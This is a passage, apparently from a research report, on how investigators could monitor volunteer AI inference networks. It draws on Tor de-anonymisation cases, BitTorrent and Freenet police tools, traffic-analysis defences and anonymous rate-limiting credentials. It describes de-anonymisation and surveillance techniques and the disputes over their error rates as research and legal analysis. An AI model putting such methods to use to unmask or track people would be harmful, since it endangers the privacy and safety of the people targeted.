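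| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in each message |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Added packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times as much traffic |

Other models benefited more. For xAI's Grok 3 mini, adding packets lowered the score of a classifier that used only packet sizes from 90% to 72%. Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most models tested. But the gain from batching is hard to predict. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and classifiers still scored 99% on them.

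A stronger defence sends messages of equal size at a constant rate, so that neither their size nor their timing carries information. This uses much more data and delays the answer, so McDonald and Bar Or preferred adding packets. Users can also ask some services to send the whole answer at once, if they are willing to wait.

Microsoft says padding has reduced the threat on its Azure service to a level the company no longer considers a practical risk, although the classifier score fell by less than five points. A drop that small can matter because a few more false alarms greatly reduce precision when targets are rare. The best classifier scored 93.4% on one model without padding, but precision for that model was only 2.3% at 10% recall in the 10,000-to-one projection.

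McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October. Some other companies declined, and several never replied. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying AI applications and found full defences in only one. Padding requires changing the format in which a service streams its answers, which most developers who build on another company's service cannot do.

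Developers of a volunteer network usually write both the client and the node software, so they control the format of the traffic. Adding padding would make it harder for an internet provider to recognise the topic of a request, whether the provider is looking for weapons research or political dissent. Padding would not stop a node's owner from reading a prompt that arrives in readable form.

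## How investigators have identified Tor users

Tor, like some volunteer AI networks, has no central operator that can look up what each user did. Police have still been identifying Tor users for more than a decade, and many of the court records are public, whereas researchers have studied the traffic of AI services mostly in laboratories. In some cases investigators took over the website that people were visiting. In others they used records from relays that outsiders ran, the timing of connections, or a mistake or payment that had little to do with Tor.

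Most of the cases involve hidden services, also called onion services, which are websites that people can reach only through Tor. Tor hides the locations of both the server and its visitors.

### Running a seized website

Playpen was a forum for sharing child sexual abuse material. Steven Chase created it as a Tor hidden service in August 2014, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Sentenced to Prison for Engaging in a Child Exploitation Enterprise*. Tor should have hidden the server's IP address, but Chase accidentally disclosed it, according to the BBC's *Child abuse site creator jailed for 30 years*. A foreign government tipped off the FBI, which arrested him on February 19, 2015.

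The FBI then moved Playpen to a government server in Virginia and kept it running for about two weeks. Controlling the server did not let the FBI identify visitors, because their connections still arrived through Tor. Judge Newsom (2019), in *United States v. Taylor*, describes how the FBI identified them with malware, which it called a network investigative technique. The malware reached visitors' computers along with content from the site and made each computer send the FBI its IP address, its name and other identifying details. The FBI asked the internet provider which customer had that address, then applied for a warrant to search the customer's home. In one of the two cases before Newsom's court, the malware reported a computer named "RyansComputer". The provider's records led to a man in Birmingham, Alabama, and agents found the evidence on devices they seized there.

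The scale of the operation emerged slowly, much of it through defence lawyers. Motherboard's *FBI hacked over 8000 computers in 120 countries based on one warrant* drew on the transcript of a court hearing in October 2016. Silicon UK's *FBI ‘Hacked 8,700 Users’ In Tor Sting* reported a slightly higher total from Colin Fieman, a federal public defender. Lawyers for David Tippens, a defendant, gave further figures in their *Opening Brief* (2017) to an appeals court.

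| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time under FBI control | 13 days; 15 by the defence's count | Motherboard; *Opening Brief* |
| Active visitors in that time | About 100,000 | *Opening Brief* |
| Computers that the malware identified | More than 8,000; about 8,700 | Motherboard; Silicon UK |
| Countries | 120 | Motherboard |
| Arrests in the United States | At least 350 | Justice Department |
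| Arrests elsewhere | At least 520 | Justice Department |

If these figures are right, the FBI identified the computers of roughly 9% of visitors, and there was about one arrest for every ten computers identified. The FBI sent the malware only to people who opened certain threads, which partly explains why it identified so few visitors' computers. The low number of arrests is harder to explain, though police still have to find out who used each address and what they did.

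The operation also spread the material it was meant to stop. Tippens's lawyers calculated that the FBI distributed at least a million pictures and videos while it ran the site, and that membership grew by 56,000, which they attributed to the FBI's improvements to the site's speed and features. Their brief says the government did not dispute the estimate of a million. The trial judge wrote that it was "easy to conclude that the Government acted outrageously here", but refused to dismiss the case. According to the Justice Department, the investigation led to the identification or rescue of 55 children in the United States and at least 186 abroad.

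### One warrant for computers anywhere

The FBI had a single warrant for all of this, from a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Virginia. At the time, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure let magistrate judges authorise searches only within their own districts, with a few exceptions. On the cover sheet of its application, the FBI gave the location of the property as eastern Virginia. The agent did not mention computers "wherever located" until page 29 of a 31-page affidavit.

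The government later argued that the malware was a tracking device, which agents may install in one district and follow into another. Newsom rejected the comparison because a tracker on a car reports the car's movements, while the malware sent identifying details once. The court held that the warrant was void and the searches unconstitutional.

Prosecutors could use the evidence anyway. US courts exclude illegally obtained evidence to deter police misconduct, and the court found that the agents had reasonably relied on a warrant signed by a magistrate judge. Ten other federal appeals courts had already reached the same result, though not all by the same reasoning. A dissenting judge thought the FBI had misled the magistrate judge.

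The lower courts were more divided. By November 2016, 14 decisions had found that the warrant broke Rule 41, and four courts had thrown out the evidence. A Virginia court held that the FBI had not needed a warrant, according to ITPro's *FBI can hack computers with no warrant, US court rules*.

Since December 1, 2016, Rule 41 has allowed a magistrate judge in a district where part of a crime may have happened to authorise a remote search of a computer anywhere if someone has concealed its location "through technological means". The amendment also lets one judge authorise searches of hacked computers in five or more districts, where agents might previously have needed up to 94 warrants. In *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants for Certain Remote Searches*, Caldwell argued for the Justice Department that the change only settles which judge agents should ask, and that they must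 still show probable cause. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules, which drafted the amendment, took the same position in a note to the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2015).

Critics thought the wording reached much further. CDT's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016), from a US digital rights group, warned that concealment "through technological means" could cover anyone on a virtual private network. It added that hacking a computer may leave it open to other intruders. A judge still has to find probable cause, so using a virtual private network is not enough to justify a search. But where agents have probable cause, the amendment removed the territorial limit that the Playpen defendants had relied on.

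### Evidence that prosecutors would not disclose

The FBI never gave defendants the full code of its malware, and it lost some convictions as a result. Jay Michaud, a school administrator in Washington State, was one of at least 137 people charged in the United States. When a judge ordered the government to reveal how the malware worked, prosecutors asked to drop the case. TechCentral.ie's *US DoJ drops child porn case to avoid disclosing Tor exploit* (2017) quotes their explanation that "Disclosure is not currently an option." Wired's *The Feds Would Rather Drop a Child Porn Case Than Give Up* (2017) reports that the prosecutors did not lack evidence.

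Tippens faced three charges and went to trial. Both sides agreed in writing that malware of this kind could change a computer's security settings and might let someone else run commands on it. To argue that a third party could have planted the images, his lawyers offered documents, apparently from WikiLeaks, about the government's ability to hack a computer without leaving a trace. The judge excluded the documents because the government said they were classified, but he then dismissed two charges, receiving and transporting the images. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Government's Motion Seeking Clarification* (2017) explains that a defendant should not have to rely on the government's word about evidence it withholds. The judge convicted Tippens of possession and sentenced him to six months.

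The secrecy also made it hard to tell whether Tor's developers had fixed the flaw. Tor Browser is a modified version of Firefox, and Tippens's lawyers argued that a Firefox update might already have fixed it, in which case the government had little left to protect. The judge answered that the code was still classified and that he had no power to declassify it.

### Relays under one operator's control

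The second group of cases began with the Tor network itself. On July 4, 2014, the Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, removed about 115 relays (lunar, 2014, *Tor Weekly News*) that had joined on January 30. Its co-founder Roger Dingledine, posting as arma (2014), wrote in *Tor security advisory* that the relays' operators had apparently been trying to identify people who ran or visited hidden services.

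Tor's design keeps any single relay from linking a user to a site, but someone who runs many relays may have one near each end of a connection. In this case, the relays marked the traffic so that their operator could recognise the same connection in two places. Dingledine advised anyone who had used hidden services between early February and July 4 to assume they were affected, though he could not say exactly what the operator had learned.

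Criminal cases revealed the operator's identity. Brian Farrell was accused of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, a drug market on Tor. In *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel*, Jones (2016) confirmed that the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University had recorded Farrell's IP address while running computers on the Tor network. The US Department of Defense had funded the research, and law enforcement obtained the address with a subpoena, a demand for records that does not require a search warrant.

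Farrell's lawyers asked for more detail about the method and about the institute's dealings with the government, but Judge Jones refused. He held that collecting the address was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because Tor users must disclose their addresses to strangers who run relays. He wrote that users are "taking a significant gamble" if they expect privacy.

In a 2019 footnote, however, Newsom's court said that people who deliberately hide their browsing can reasonably expect it to stay private. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the FBI took information from people's own computers in the Playpen cases, while the institute recorded addresses that users' software had sent to its relays. But Jones didn't address the fact that Tor users give their address to the first relay on the understanding that its operator won't know which site they are visiting. The 2014 relays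 were useful to investigators because, together, they could link users' addresses to the sites they visited.

The ethical dispute concerned everyone else whose traffic passed through the relays. In *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* (2015), the Tor Project accused the FBI of paying Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million for a sweep of hidden-service users. The Tor Project had seen no sign of a warrant or of approval by the university's ethics board, and argued that police were avoiding the rules of evidence by outsourcing their work. A university spokesperson asked for better evidence and was not aware of any payment, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Why the Tor attack matters*. The court order confirms the military funding and the subpoena but does not mention an FBI payment, so the $1 million remains an allegation.

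Carnegie Mellon hosts CERT, a centre to which researchers report security flaws so that developers can fix them. In *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier also criticised CERT, writing that it had known about this flaw without telling the Tor Project and had therefore lost its credibility as an honest broker.

It is unclear how many people the relays identified. Early reports linked the relays to two defendants, Farrell and a man accused of possessing child sexual abuse material. The Tor Project removed the relays, fixed the flaw and published what it knew. It later set up procedures to find large groups of relays that seem to belong to one operator.

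### Timing analysis in Germany

In September 2024, German journalists reported that police had identified a Tor user by timing analysis while investigating Boystown, a child abuse site that German authorities had shut down in 2021. Daniel Mossbrucker, one of the reporters, told the broadcaster DW that investigators had monitored parts of the Tor network and followed data of a recognisable size from relay to relay until it reached the user. He said this was "previously considered practically impossible", and thought only government agencies could do it because it takes so much monitoring.

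The user had been running Ricochet, a chat program in which each person's computer acts as a hidden service. According to a reconstruction by Tor Project staff members isabela and pavel (2024) in *Is Tor still safe to use?*, investigators probably found out which relay the user connected to first, known as the guard, and then used records of connection times to identify the user. This was easier because Ricochet revealed when the user was online and few other people were using the same guard. People who browse through Tor for short periods are less exposed.

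The Tor Project's main reply was that the software was out of date. The user's version of Ricochet lacked Vanguards, a protection that makes it harder to discover someone's guard. Ricochet-Refresh, a maintained fork, has included Vanguards since June 2022, which should reassure people who use the fork now. But the reply is a weak criticism of the person police identified, because the Tor Project dates the attacks to between 2019 and 2021, when even an up-to-date copy of the fork lacked the built-in protection. An add-on offered similar protection, but the user did not have that either.

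Much about the case is still unclear. The journalists showed their documents to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, but gave the Tor Project only a vague outline. In October 2024, the project said that the exact method was unknown and that it could not confirm whether the service in question had Vanguards. It confirmed that one user had been identified but left open what legal authority the police had. Since the attacks, the project's staff have flagged thousands of suspicious relays, which the trusted servers that maintain Tor's relay list then voted to remove.

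### Mistakes, undercover work and payments

Investigators have identified some Tor users without having to defeat Tor. Chase exposed Playpen's server by misconfiguring it. Ross Ulbricht, who founded the drug market Silk Road, made his mistake outside Tor. He promoted the new site on public forums under a username that he later used in a post giving an email address with his own name. A federal agent also worked undercover on the site's staff, and was chatting with Ulbricht online when the FBI arrested Ulbricht in a San Francisco library and closed the site in October 2013.

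Bitcoin payments exposed Welcome to Video, a hidden service that sold videos of child sexual abuse from June 2015 to March 2018. Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, records every payment under addresses instead of names, but exchanges that sell bitcoin often know who their customers are. Richard Downing, a deputy assistant attorney general in the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said the inquiry began in August 2017 with illicit payments on the darknet, and investigators discovered the nature of the site by tracing the money.

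The Justice Department's *South Korean National and Hundreds of Others Charged Worldwide in the Takedown* reports that tax investigators traced the payments to the site's administrator, Jong Woo Son, and to a server in South Korea. Police arrested him there in March 2018 and seized the server. The site had given each user a personal bitcoin address when they opened an account, so police could use the server's records to connect customers with payments.

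The agencies sent leads to 38 countries, and police arrested 337 people. At least 23 children who were being abused by users of the site were rescued. Everyone who opened an account received a bitcoin address, so the more than one million addresses on the server are not a count of people who bought videos. US authorities said they had traced the payments but gave few details of how. The payment trail lay outside the Tor network, so Tor's developers had nothing to fix.

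Running a large site also means working with other people. The Post Millennial's *FBI, DOJ arrest ringleaders of dark web child porn exploitation networks* covers a more recent US case, announced after Kash Patel became FBI director in 2025. The sites' leaders recruited moderators, held staff meetings and tracked members' contributions. At least nine people were prosecuted, out of over 120,000 users across the sites. Organisers may be easier to find than visitors, because they spend more time on a site and deal with more people.

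### How AI networks differ

In most of these investigations, police knew about an illegal site before they knew who used it, so every visitor was a plausible suspect. The FBI based its Playpen warrant on this reasoning, although Tippens's lawyers argued that the home page was too unremarkable to show visitors what the site was for. Using AI Horde or Petals does not suggest illegal activity, and a search of everyone on such a network would probably collect mostly harmless requests. The FBI's argument would therefore be very hard to repeat for these networks, and an investigation would more likely start with a particular request or an existing suspect.

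Investigators also benefited from places that people kept returning to, such as a forum or a shop with customer accounts. Only some AI networks have a comparable place.

| Network | Where users return | Payment records |
|---|---|---|
| AI Horde | The coordinator | None for ordinary requests; monthly payments from some supporters |
| BeeNet | The coordinator | The operator's records of completed jobs |
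| Cocoon | The app that passes on their prompts | Cryptocurrency payments by app developers to hardware owners |
| Petals | No central place, except a chat website if they use one | None in the published design |
| Mesh LLM | No central server for requests; two relays help some computers connect | None in the published description |
| SwarmLLM | No central place, except a commercial provider if they choose one | The user's account with that provider |
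| PlanetServe | A committee that registers users but doesn't receive their prompts | None in the published design |
| Open Ollama servers | Any server they happen to reuse | None |

AI Horde is structured most like Playpen, because all requests pass through one coordinator. But the coordinator can ordinarily record users' IP addresses, which Playpen's server could not. Police who already knew of a dangerous request could ask for those records and would not need malware. If the user had connected through a virtual private network, the records might lead only to the company that ran it.

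The Carnegie Mellon case is the closer parallel to Petals. The owner of an early Petals node may receive both the user's address and hidden states that reveal the prompt, so one volunteer can link the two. The 2014 operator needed many relays to make that kind of link. Jones's argument about disclosing an address to strangers would apply at least as directly to Petals, although his ruling did not concern the content of anyone's messages. Police who watch file-sharing networks also rely on addresses that users' software gives to other participants.

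PlanetServe is designed to hide the user's address from the node that answers, which makes it more like Tor than the other AI networks are. The German case shows that this kind of protection can depend on how many people use a network and how long they stay connected. A young network with few users may hide them less well than Tor does, even if its design is sound, but nobody has tested PlanetServe against a real investigation.

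Payment records from AI inference networks would often identify someone other than the person who wrote the prompt. Welcome to Video's customers paid the site, so investigators could trace payments between them and its administrator. On Cocoon, the ledger may show who supplied the computing power and which developer bought it, but not which of the app's users wrote a prompt. BeeNet's operator has more useful records because it receives the jobs and can see which accounts pay for them.

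An IP address may also be weaker evidence than it was in the Tor cases. The FBI's malware took addresses from the visitors' own computers, and searches of their homes then found illegal images. An address from an AI network may belong to a volunteer who was forwarding or processing a stranger's request. Even if the address is the user's, a written answer about a weapon or a piece of malicious code may leave no trace on their computer after the chat window is closed, or may be something a researcher could lawfully have.

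On any of these networks, someone who types their name into a prompt or reuses a username from elsewhere can be identified, even if the network hides their IP address perfectly. If someone runs a model entirely on their own computer, police would have to find them another way, such as through an informant or something they did with the model's answer.

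## How police monitor file-sharing networks from inside

Police can monitor a file-sharing network by joining it, because anyone may run the software and each participant's computer exchanges data with strangers' computers. To investigate Tor users, they often had to take over a website or get records from people who ran relays. Many volunteer AI networks are open in the same way as file-sharing networks, which makes file-sharing the closest precedent for an officer who runs a node and records the data it receives.

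### Finding known files on BitTorrent

BitTorrent is a peer-to-peer network, meaning that users copy files from one another instead of from a central server. To download a video, for example, a user first gets a torrent, a small text file with instructions for finding and assembling the video's pieces. The user's software fetches the pieces from other people who have the same torrent, then offers them to others from a shared folder.

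Investigators recognise illegal files by their hashes. *United States of America v. Peter Braun* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin) explains that a hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a much larger string of data. The same file always produces the same hash, and almost any change produces a different one. With the common algorithm SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Once someone has identified a picture as child sexual abuse material, a computer can find exact copies without anyone having to look at the picture again.

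*United States of America v. Anthony Espinoza Gonzales* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2020) describes the tools used in one FBI case. A program called Torrential Downpour Receptor searches public BitTorrent indexes for IP addresses that have requested torrents of interest. It reports them to the Child Online Protection System (COPS), a database of leads from investigations around the world. A second program, Torrential Downpour, contacts one of these addresses and requests the files. Ordinary BitTorrent software collects pieces of a file from many people at once, but the government says Torrential Downpour downloads from a single address, so the download is evidence of what that address was sharing. The government also says the program never shares the files with anyone else.

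A lead from the first program is weak evidence by itself. The government conceded that the program can flag an address that has a torrent but none of the files, and that it sometimes looks at lawful torrents with a connection to abuse material. In the Arizona case, agents based their search warrant on the downloads instead.

Police have used such methods widely for more than a decade. *Strengthening Forensic Investigations of Child Pornography on P2P Networks* (Liberatore, Levine and Shields, 2010) reported that data from file-sharing networks had supported hundreds of warrants. Two years later, police in all 50 US states were using a monitoring system described in *Efficient Tagging of Remote Peers During Child Pornography Investigations* (Liberatore, Levine and colleagues, 2012). US task forces on internet crimes against children conducted more than 81,000 investigations in the 2019 fiscal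 year, according to the *Fourth National Juvenile Online Victimization Study (N-JOV4)*, but that total includes crimes that don't involve file-sharing.

Monitoring on this scale takes little equipment. In *Spying the World from your Laptop* (2010), Le Blond, Legout and colleagues used one machine to collect 148 million IP addresses from BitTorrent in 103 days. Many people who try to hide their address also expose it at times. In *Measurement and Analysis of Child Pornography Trafficking on P2P Networks* (2015), Hurley, Prusty and colleagues studied a year of police observations of two other networks, eMule and Gnutella, and found that over 90% of regular Tor users also connected without Tor at some point.

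### Testing the software in court

Anthony Gonzales faced eight charges of distributing files that the FBI said it had downloaded from his tablet. When officers seized the tablet in February 2017, it held traces of the torrents but not the eight files. The distribution charges therefore depended on whether Torrential Downpour had downloaded the files from that device.

The court let defence experts test the program at an FBI office but not take a copy, because a leak could severely hamper investigations. Over three days in October 2019, the experts tried eight ways of deleting a harmless file and eight ways of moving it out of the shared folder. Torrential Downpour never downloaded the file, as the government had predicted. In some tests it still recorded that the computer had the file, which the defence reported as failure rates of 10% and 40%. The judge disagreed because the target computer's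 own BitTorrent software had wrongly announced that the file was available.

In ten more tests, Torrential Downpour never switched to another address when the target stopped sending. Ten successes are limited evidence, because a program that made random mistakes 26% of the time would still pass all ten tests about once in 20 attempts. The judge ordered two further tests to check whether the program could confuse two computers that share an address or two investigations running at once. He refused the defence access to COPS, which holds the addresses of suspects and officers, and found no legal authority to make the government commission independent testing.

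The U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska also found that the defence needed to test Torrential Downpour. In November 2019, it ordered the government to hand over the program, according to *United States v. Schwier* (2020). A list of filings in NACDL's *Challenging digital evidence obtained through Roundup and Torrential Downpour* indicates that in January 2020 the government moved to dismiss the two charges based on the program, and that the court agreed in February. The other charges, based on evidence that police seized from the defendant's premises, remained. The titles of the filings don't give the government's reason for the dismissal, though prosecutors had also dropped a Playpen case to keep the FBI's malware secret.

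Defendants have had less success arguing that police need a warrant to use the program. In *United States v. Ewing* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that using Torrential Downpour to download files from a BitTorrent user was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eleventh Circuit affirms conviction repeat child pornography offender* explains that the user had made the files publicly available, so the downloads violated neither his privacy nor his property rights. The Eighth Circuit had ruled the same way in 2020.

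### Who asked for the file on Freenet

On BitTorrent, the computer that supplies a file is the one that has it. Responsibility is harder to establish on Freenet. That network was renamed Hyphanet in March 2023, when a redesigned system took the name Freenet, according to Freenet's *Research Papers*. Court records still call the original network Freenet.

Freenet's software splits each file into encrypted blocks and spreads them over many users' computers. According to *United States v. Eric Robert Johnson*, an appeals court ruling from July 2026, a computer requests a file by asking its peers, the computers it connects to directly, for the blocks. A peer that lacks a block passes the request on to its own peers, and a request can travel up to 18 steps. Each peer learns the IP address of the computer that contacted it, but not whether that computer started the request or was only relaying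 it.

Brian Levine, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, and his colleagues developed a way to tell requesters from relayers by counting requests. *United States of America v. Alden Dickerman* (Kelly, 2020) gives an example from an investigator's testimony, in which a file has 1,000 blocks and every computer has ten peers. The requester sends about 100 requests to each of its peers, so if the police computer is one of them, it receives about 100. If the police computer is instead a peer of a relayer, it receives about ten, because the relayer divides the roughly 100 requests it received among its own ten peers.

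Levine and colleagues turned this comparison into a probability with Bayes' rule. If *x* is the number of requests that the police computer receives, then

P(requester | *x*) = P(*x* | requester) P(requester) / [P(*x* | requester) P(requester) + P(*x* | relayer) P(relayer)]

Here P(*x* | requester) is the probability of receiving *x* requests from someone who wants the file, and P(requester) is the probability, before counting requests, that the sender wants the file. In the example, if both explanations are equally probable before the count, they remain equally probable at about 40 requests, while a count near 100 overwhelmingly favours the explanation that the sender wants the file.

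Freenet Roundup, the police version of Freenet, takes part in the network like any other copy but logs requests that appear to have come from nearby in the network. A police server compares the requested blocks with a library of hashes from known abuse material. It ignores requests that don't match and applies the formula to the rest. Investigators can then ask the internet provider who was using the IP address.

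Levine and colleagues published the method in *Statistical Detection of Downloaders in Freenet* (2017) and a revised version in *A Forensically Sound Method of Identifying Downloaders and Uploaders in Freenet* (2020). The method's false-positive rate is the share of relayers it mistakes for requesters or uploaders.

| Source | Basis | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper, downloaders | Real network data and files linked to abuse material | About 2% |
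| 2020 paper, downloaders | Measurements of real requests for abuse material | 0.2%, plus or minus 0.3 points |
| 2020 paper, uploaders | Tests on the live network | 0.9%, plus or minus 1.8 points |
| Levine's testimony in the Johnson case | His report on the method | At most 2.3% |

The 2020 version found 44% of uploaders, so it missed more than half. Both papers also used simulations.

The difference between a false-positive rate of 2.3% and one of 0.2% can matter a great deal. Suppose that, for every neighbour who wants a file, ten others relay requests for it, and that the method flags everyone who wants it. At the higher rate, 81% of the people flagged would want the file, compared with 98% at the lower rate.

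### The dispute over the error rates

Freenet's developers reject the 2017 method altogether. Hyphanet's *The discredited Levine 2017 approach is still used* argues that the method wrongly assumes a computer divides its requests evenly among its peers. The real software sends more requests to peers with more connections. A police computer with many connections could therefore receive many requests from someone who is only relaying them.

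Hyphanet's developers also dispute how Levine's group measured its false positives. Each request carries a counter of its remaining steps. They say the group assumed that a false positive would produce requests for one file from the same neighbour with different counters. But requests from one neighbour nearly always follow the same route and arrive with the same counter, so this check would miss most false positives. The objection is serious because, with real suspects, researchers can't easily find out who actually wanted the file.

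Hyphanet's *Statistical results without false positives check are most likely wrong* applies the first objection to figures from a real investigation. Police had received 383 requests in just over two hours from a computer with about 50 peers, for a file that needed at least 12,723 blocks. The developers calculated that if one of its neighbours, with only seven peers, had been downloading the file instead, the 50-peer computer would have relayed about 388 requests to the police, almost exactly the number observed. They added up the connections of the neighbour's active peers incorrectly, getting 119 instead of 109. The correct result is about 423 requests, which is still close enough to support their point.

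However, the developers had to guess how many peers the police computer had, and chose 70. Their example shows that relaying could explain the evidence, but not how often it would. They call the situation typical, but calculating a false-positive rate requires considering the whole range of situations, including those in which a relayer sends far fewer requests.

Hyphanet acknowledges that Levine's group changed its method in response, but complains that the group kept defending the 2017 version in court. The 2020 paper comes closest to a reply. It derives formulas for the method's error rate, uses measurements of the live network to choose the method's settings, and reports that courts "uniformly upheld" the method in cases where the paper's authors took part. Hyphanet calls claims in the 2020 paper obviously false, but its detailed objections are to the 2017 method.

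The developers had a stronger case against an earlier technique. Hyphanet's *Police departments tracking efforts based on false statistics* examines documents from Missouri police, who claimed almost no false positives. The police had relied on how the step counter worked before Freenet changed it in 2008. The developers calculate that a computer with ten peers could relay requests from an average of five of them without changing the counter. The flagged computer would then be the true source only one time in six, so 83% of flags would be wrong.

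Neither side of the Levine dispute is independent, but the developers accept that Freenet can't fully protect people who connect to strangers. Outside researchers agree. In 2024, Xu, Yang and colleagues wrote in *A De-anonymization Attack against Downloaders in Freenet* that Levine's work had exposed a fundamental design defect. They also found a different weakness that let them identify every downloader in their tests with almost no false positives, and they worked with the developers on a patch that removed it.

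### What judges did with the Freenet evidence

A judge may know little about the method when signing a warrant, as Alden Dickerman's case shows. In April 2015, police received requests from his address for 69 blocks of an illegal file within about two minutes. The officer stated in the affidavit that the number and timing of the requests pointed to the original requester, but did not mention Levine, the algorithm or an error rate. The judge who signed the warrant later testified that some of the technical details were "Greek" to him.

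The Eighth Circuit upheld Dickerman's conviction without deciding whether the affidavit had established probable cause. Kelly explained that the officers had reasonably relied on a signed warrant. They also knew that every similar Freenet investigation by the same investigator had turned up abuse material. That record supports the method only imperfectly, because police could also find abuse material in the home of someone the method had wrongly flagged. Nearly a third of all Freenet requests were for known abuse material, according to the 2020 paper.

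In the Johnson case, Freenet Roundup flagged three requests from one address between May 29 and June 8, 2021. If each flag had an independent 2.3% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only about once in 82,000 cases. But the flags may not be independent, because a computer that often relays requests for the same neighbour could be wrongly flagged repeatedly. The FBI searched Eric Johnson's home and found abuse material. He pleaded guilty, received a ten-year sentence, and appealed, arguing that police needed a warrant to monitor his requests.

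His lawyer argued that the government had been "broadly surveilling Freenet over a period of years", according to Courthouse News' *First Circuit reckons with probe of peer-to-peer Freenet software* (2025). One judge replied that police weren't monitoring everything he did on Freenet and wouldn't care if he were looking for a used car.

The First Circuit ruled against Johnson in July 2026. He had used Opennet, the mode that connects users to strangers, even though Freenet warned him that someone with "moderate resources" might trace his activity. The judges compared Freenet Roundup to an undercover officer whom a suspect invites to take part in a crime. They did not decide whether the same reasoning applies to Darknet, a mode that connects users only to peers they have chosen.

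Neither appeals court settled the dispute over error rates. The First Circuit mentioned Levine's figure of 2.3% in a footnote but decided the case on privacy grounds. Trial judges have heard Levine testify, and they may also learn from the computer science chapter he co-wrote for the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for US judges. The chapter is listed in *Publications*, from his research group, Rescue Lab.

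### What would work on an AI network

An officer could join AI Horde or Petals by running an ordinary node. A Petals node could show the officer a user's address and the hidden states of their prompt, while an AI Horde node would show only the prompt. Private parties can join too. *Forensic Investigation of the OneSwarm Anonymous Filesharing System* points out that private investigators face fewer restrictions than police and could use the same techniques in copyright lawsuits.

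PlanetServe, like Freenet, makes it hard to tell who originated a request, because the address a node sees belongs to a user who is forwarding someone else's prompt. Levine's method would be of little help, since it depends on the hundreds or thousands of requests that one large file generates, and a PlanetServe prompt travelled in only four pieces in the published tests.

Police nodes would also miss most requests. On BitTorrent, a file may stay in someone's shared folder for weeks, and an officer can contact that computer at any time, but a prompt passes through an inference network only once. If police ran 5% of the nodes and the network assigned requests evenly, police would miss 95% of requests. If a user split a harmful task into seven prompts, police would have a 30% chance of receiving at least one, but less than one chance in a billion of receiving all seven.

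Torrential Downpour downloads files without sharing them, and defence experts found no sign that it uploaded any. But an officer's AI node would have to answer prompts to stay in the network. If it only collected them, it would look faulty, and clients or the coordinator would send their requests elsewhere. By answering, it might write malicious code for a criminal, much as the FBI distributed abuse material while it ran Playpen.

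The biggest obstacle is that the hash of a new prompt or answer won't be in the police library. Even if a model had only two plausible choices for each token, a 100-token answer could take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, each with its own hash. Hash matching could catch a harmful prompt that people copy exactly from a website, or a known abuse image that someone uploads to a model. Changing one character of the prompt would prevent a match. A newly generated image has no match until police find it and add its hash to their library.

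Freenet Roundup could discard requests for unknown files without revealing their contents to police. Without hashes to match, a police node on an AI network would have to run a classifier on everyone's prompts, including questions about illness, work and family. The First Circuit's opinion, published by FindLaw, relied partly on the fact that Freenet reveals little about its users' lives. A defendant who had used an AI network might therefore have a stronger argument for privacy.

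Dangerous requests are also likely to be far rarer on AI networks than requests for known abuse material were on Freenet, where they made up nearly a third of all requests. The earlier AI example used an assumed rate of one dangerous request in 10,000.

Courts could still ask how often a method identifies the wrong computer, and experts could test this by sending requests from computers they control. Courts would also need to know how often the classifier misjudges a prompt, which is harder to test because people may disagree about what counts as dangerous. In the worked example, only 0.9% of flagged requests were dangerous. If police identified the right computer 97.7% of the time, whether or not the classifier was right, about 0.9% of flags would lead to the sender of a dangerous request.

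## What rules could be built into the protocol

Police who join a network see only the requests that reach their nodes. A network's developers could instead write rules into the protocol, the steps that every client, node and coordinator follows when exchanging messages. Most published designs for such rules aim to prevent overuse or cheating, so their effect on dangerous use has to be inferred from how they work.

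### Limiting use without naming the user

A protocol can limit how many requests each account sends. This would slow down fraudsters who need text for thousands of victims, and people who send hundreds of variations of a prompt until one gets through. It would not stop someone who splits a harmful task into seven requests, because a limit low enough to block them would make the network useless to everyone else.

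A limit also fails if one person can open many accounts (a Sybil attack). On BeeNet, for example, anyone can generate new keys for free. The network therefore has to tie accounts to something scarce, such as an identity document or money. With ordinary accounts, whoever checks the document can connect each prompt to a name.

Anonymous credentials let a service enforce a limit without making that connection. One kind uses blind signatures. The client picks a random number *m*, disguises it with a second random number *r*, and sends the result to an issuer, who checks the user's identity and signs without learning *m*. With the common RSA method, the issuer computes

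(*m* · *r*<sup>*e*</sup>)<sup>*d*</sup> = *m*<sup>*d*</sup> · *r* (mod *n*)

Here *e* and *n* are public and *d* is the issuer's secret key. The client divides by *r* and keeps *m*<sup>*d*</sup>, a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. It can later use the signed number as a token for one request. The service checks that the signature is valid and that the token hasn't been used, but can't tell whose it is. *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (2024) applies a variant of this to paid AI access. Users buy tokens while logged in, then log out and use them anonymously.

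*STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) replaces much of the cryptography with trusted hardware. A user proves their identity once and receives a credential. With each request, the client sends the encrypted credential, the current time period and a counter to a trusted execution environment on the service's server, where a program turns them into a one-time identifier. Reusing a counter value produces the same identifier, so the service can refuse the repeat, but it can't link different identifiers to one user. One processor core handled about 13,900 checks per second. The design depends on a sound identity check at registration, and users still have to hide their IP addresses by other means, such as Tor.

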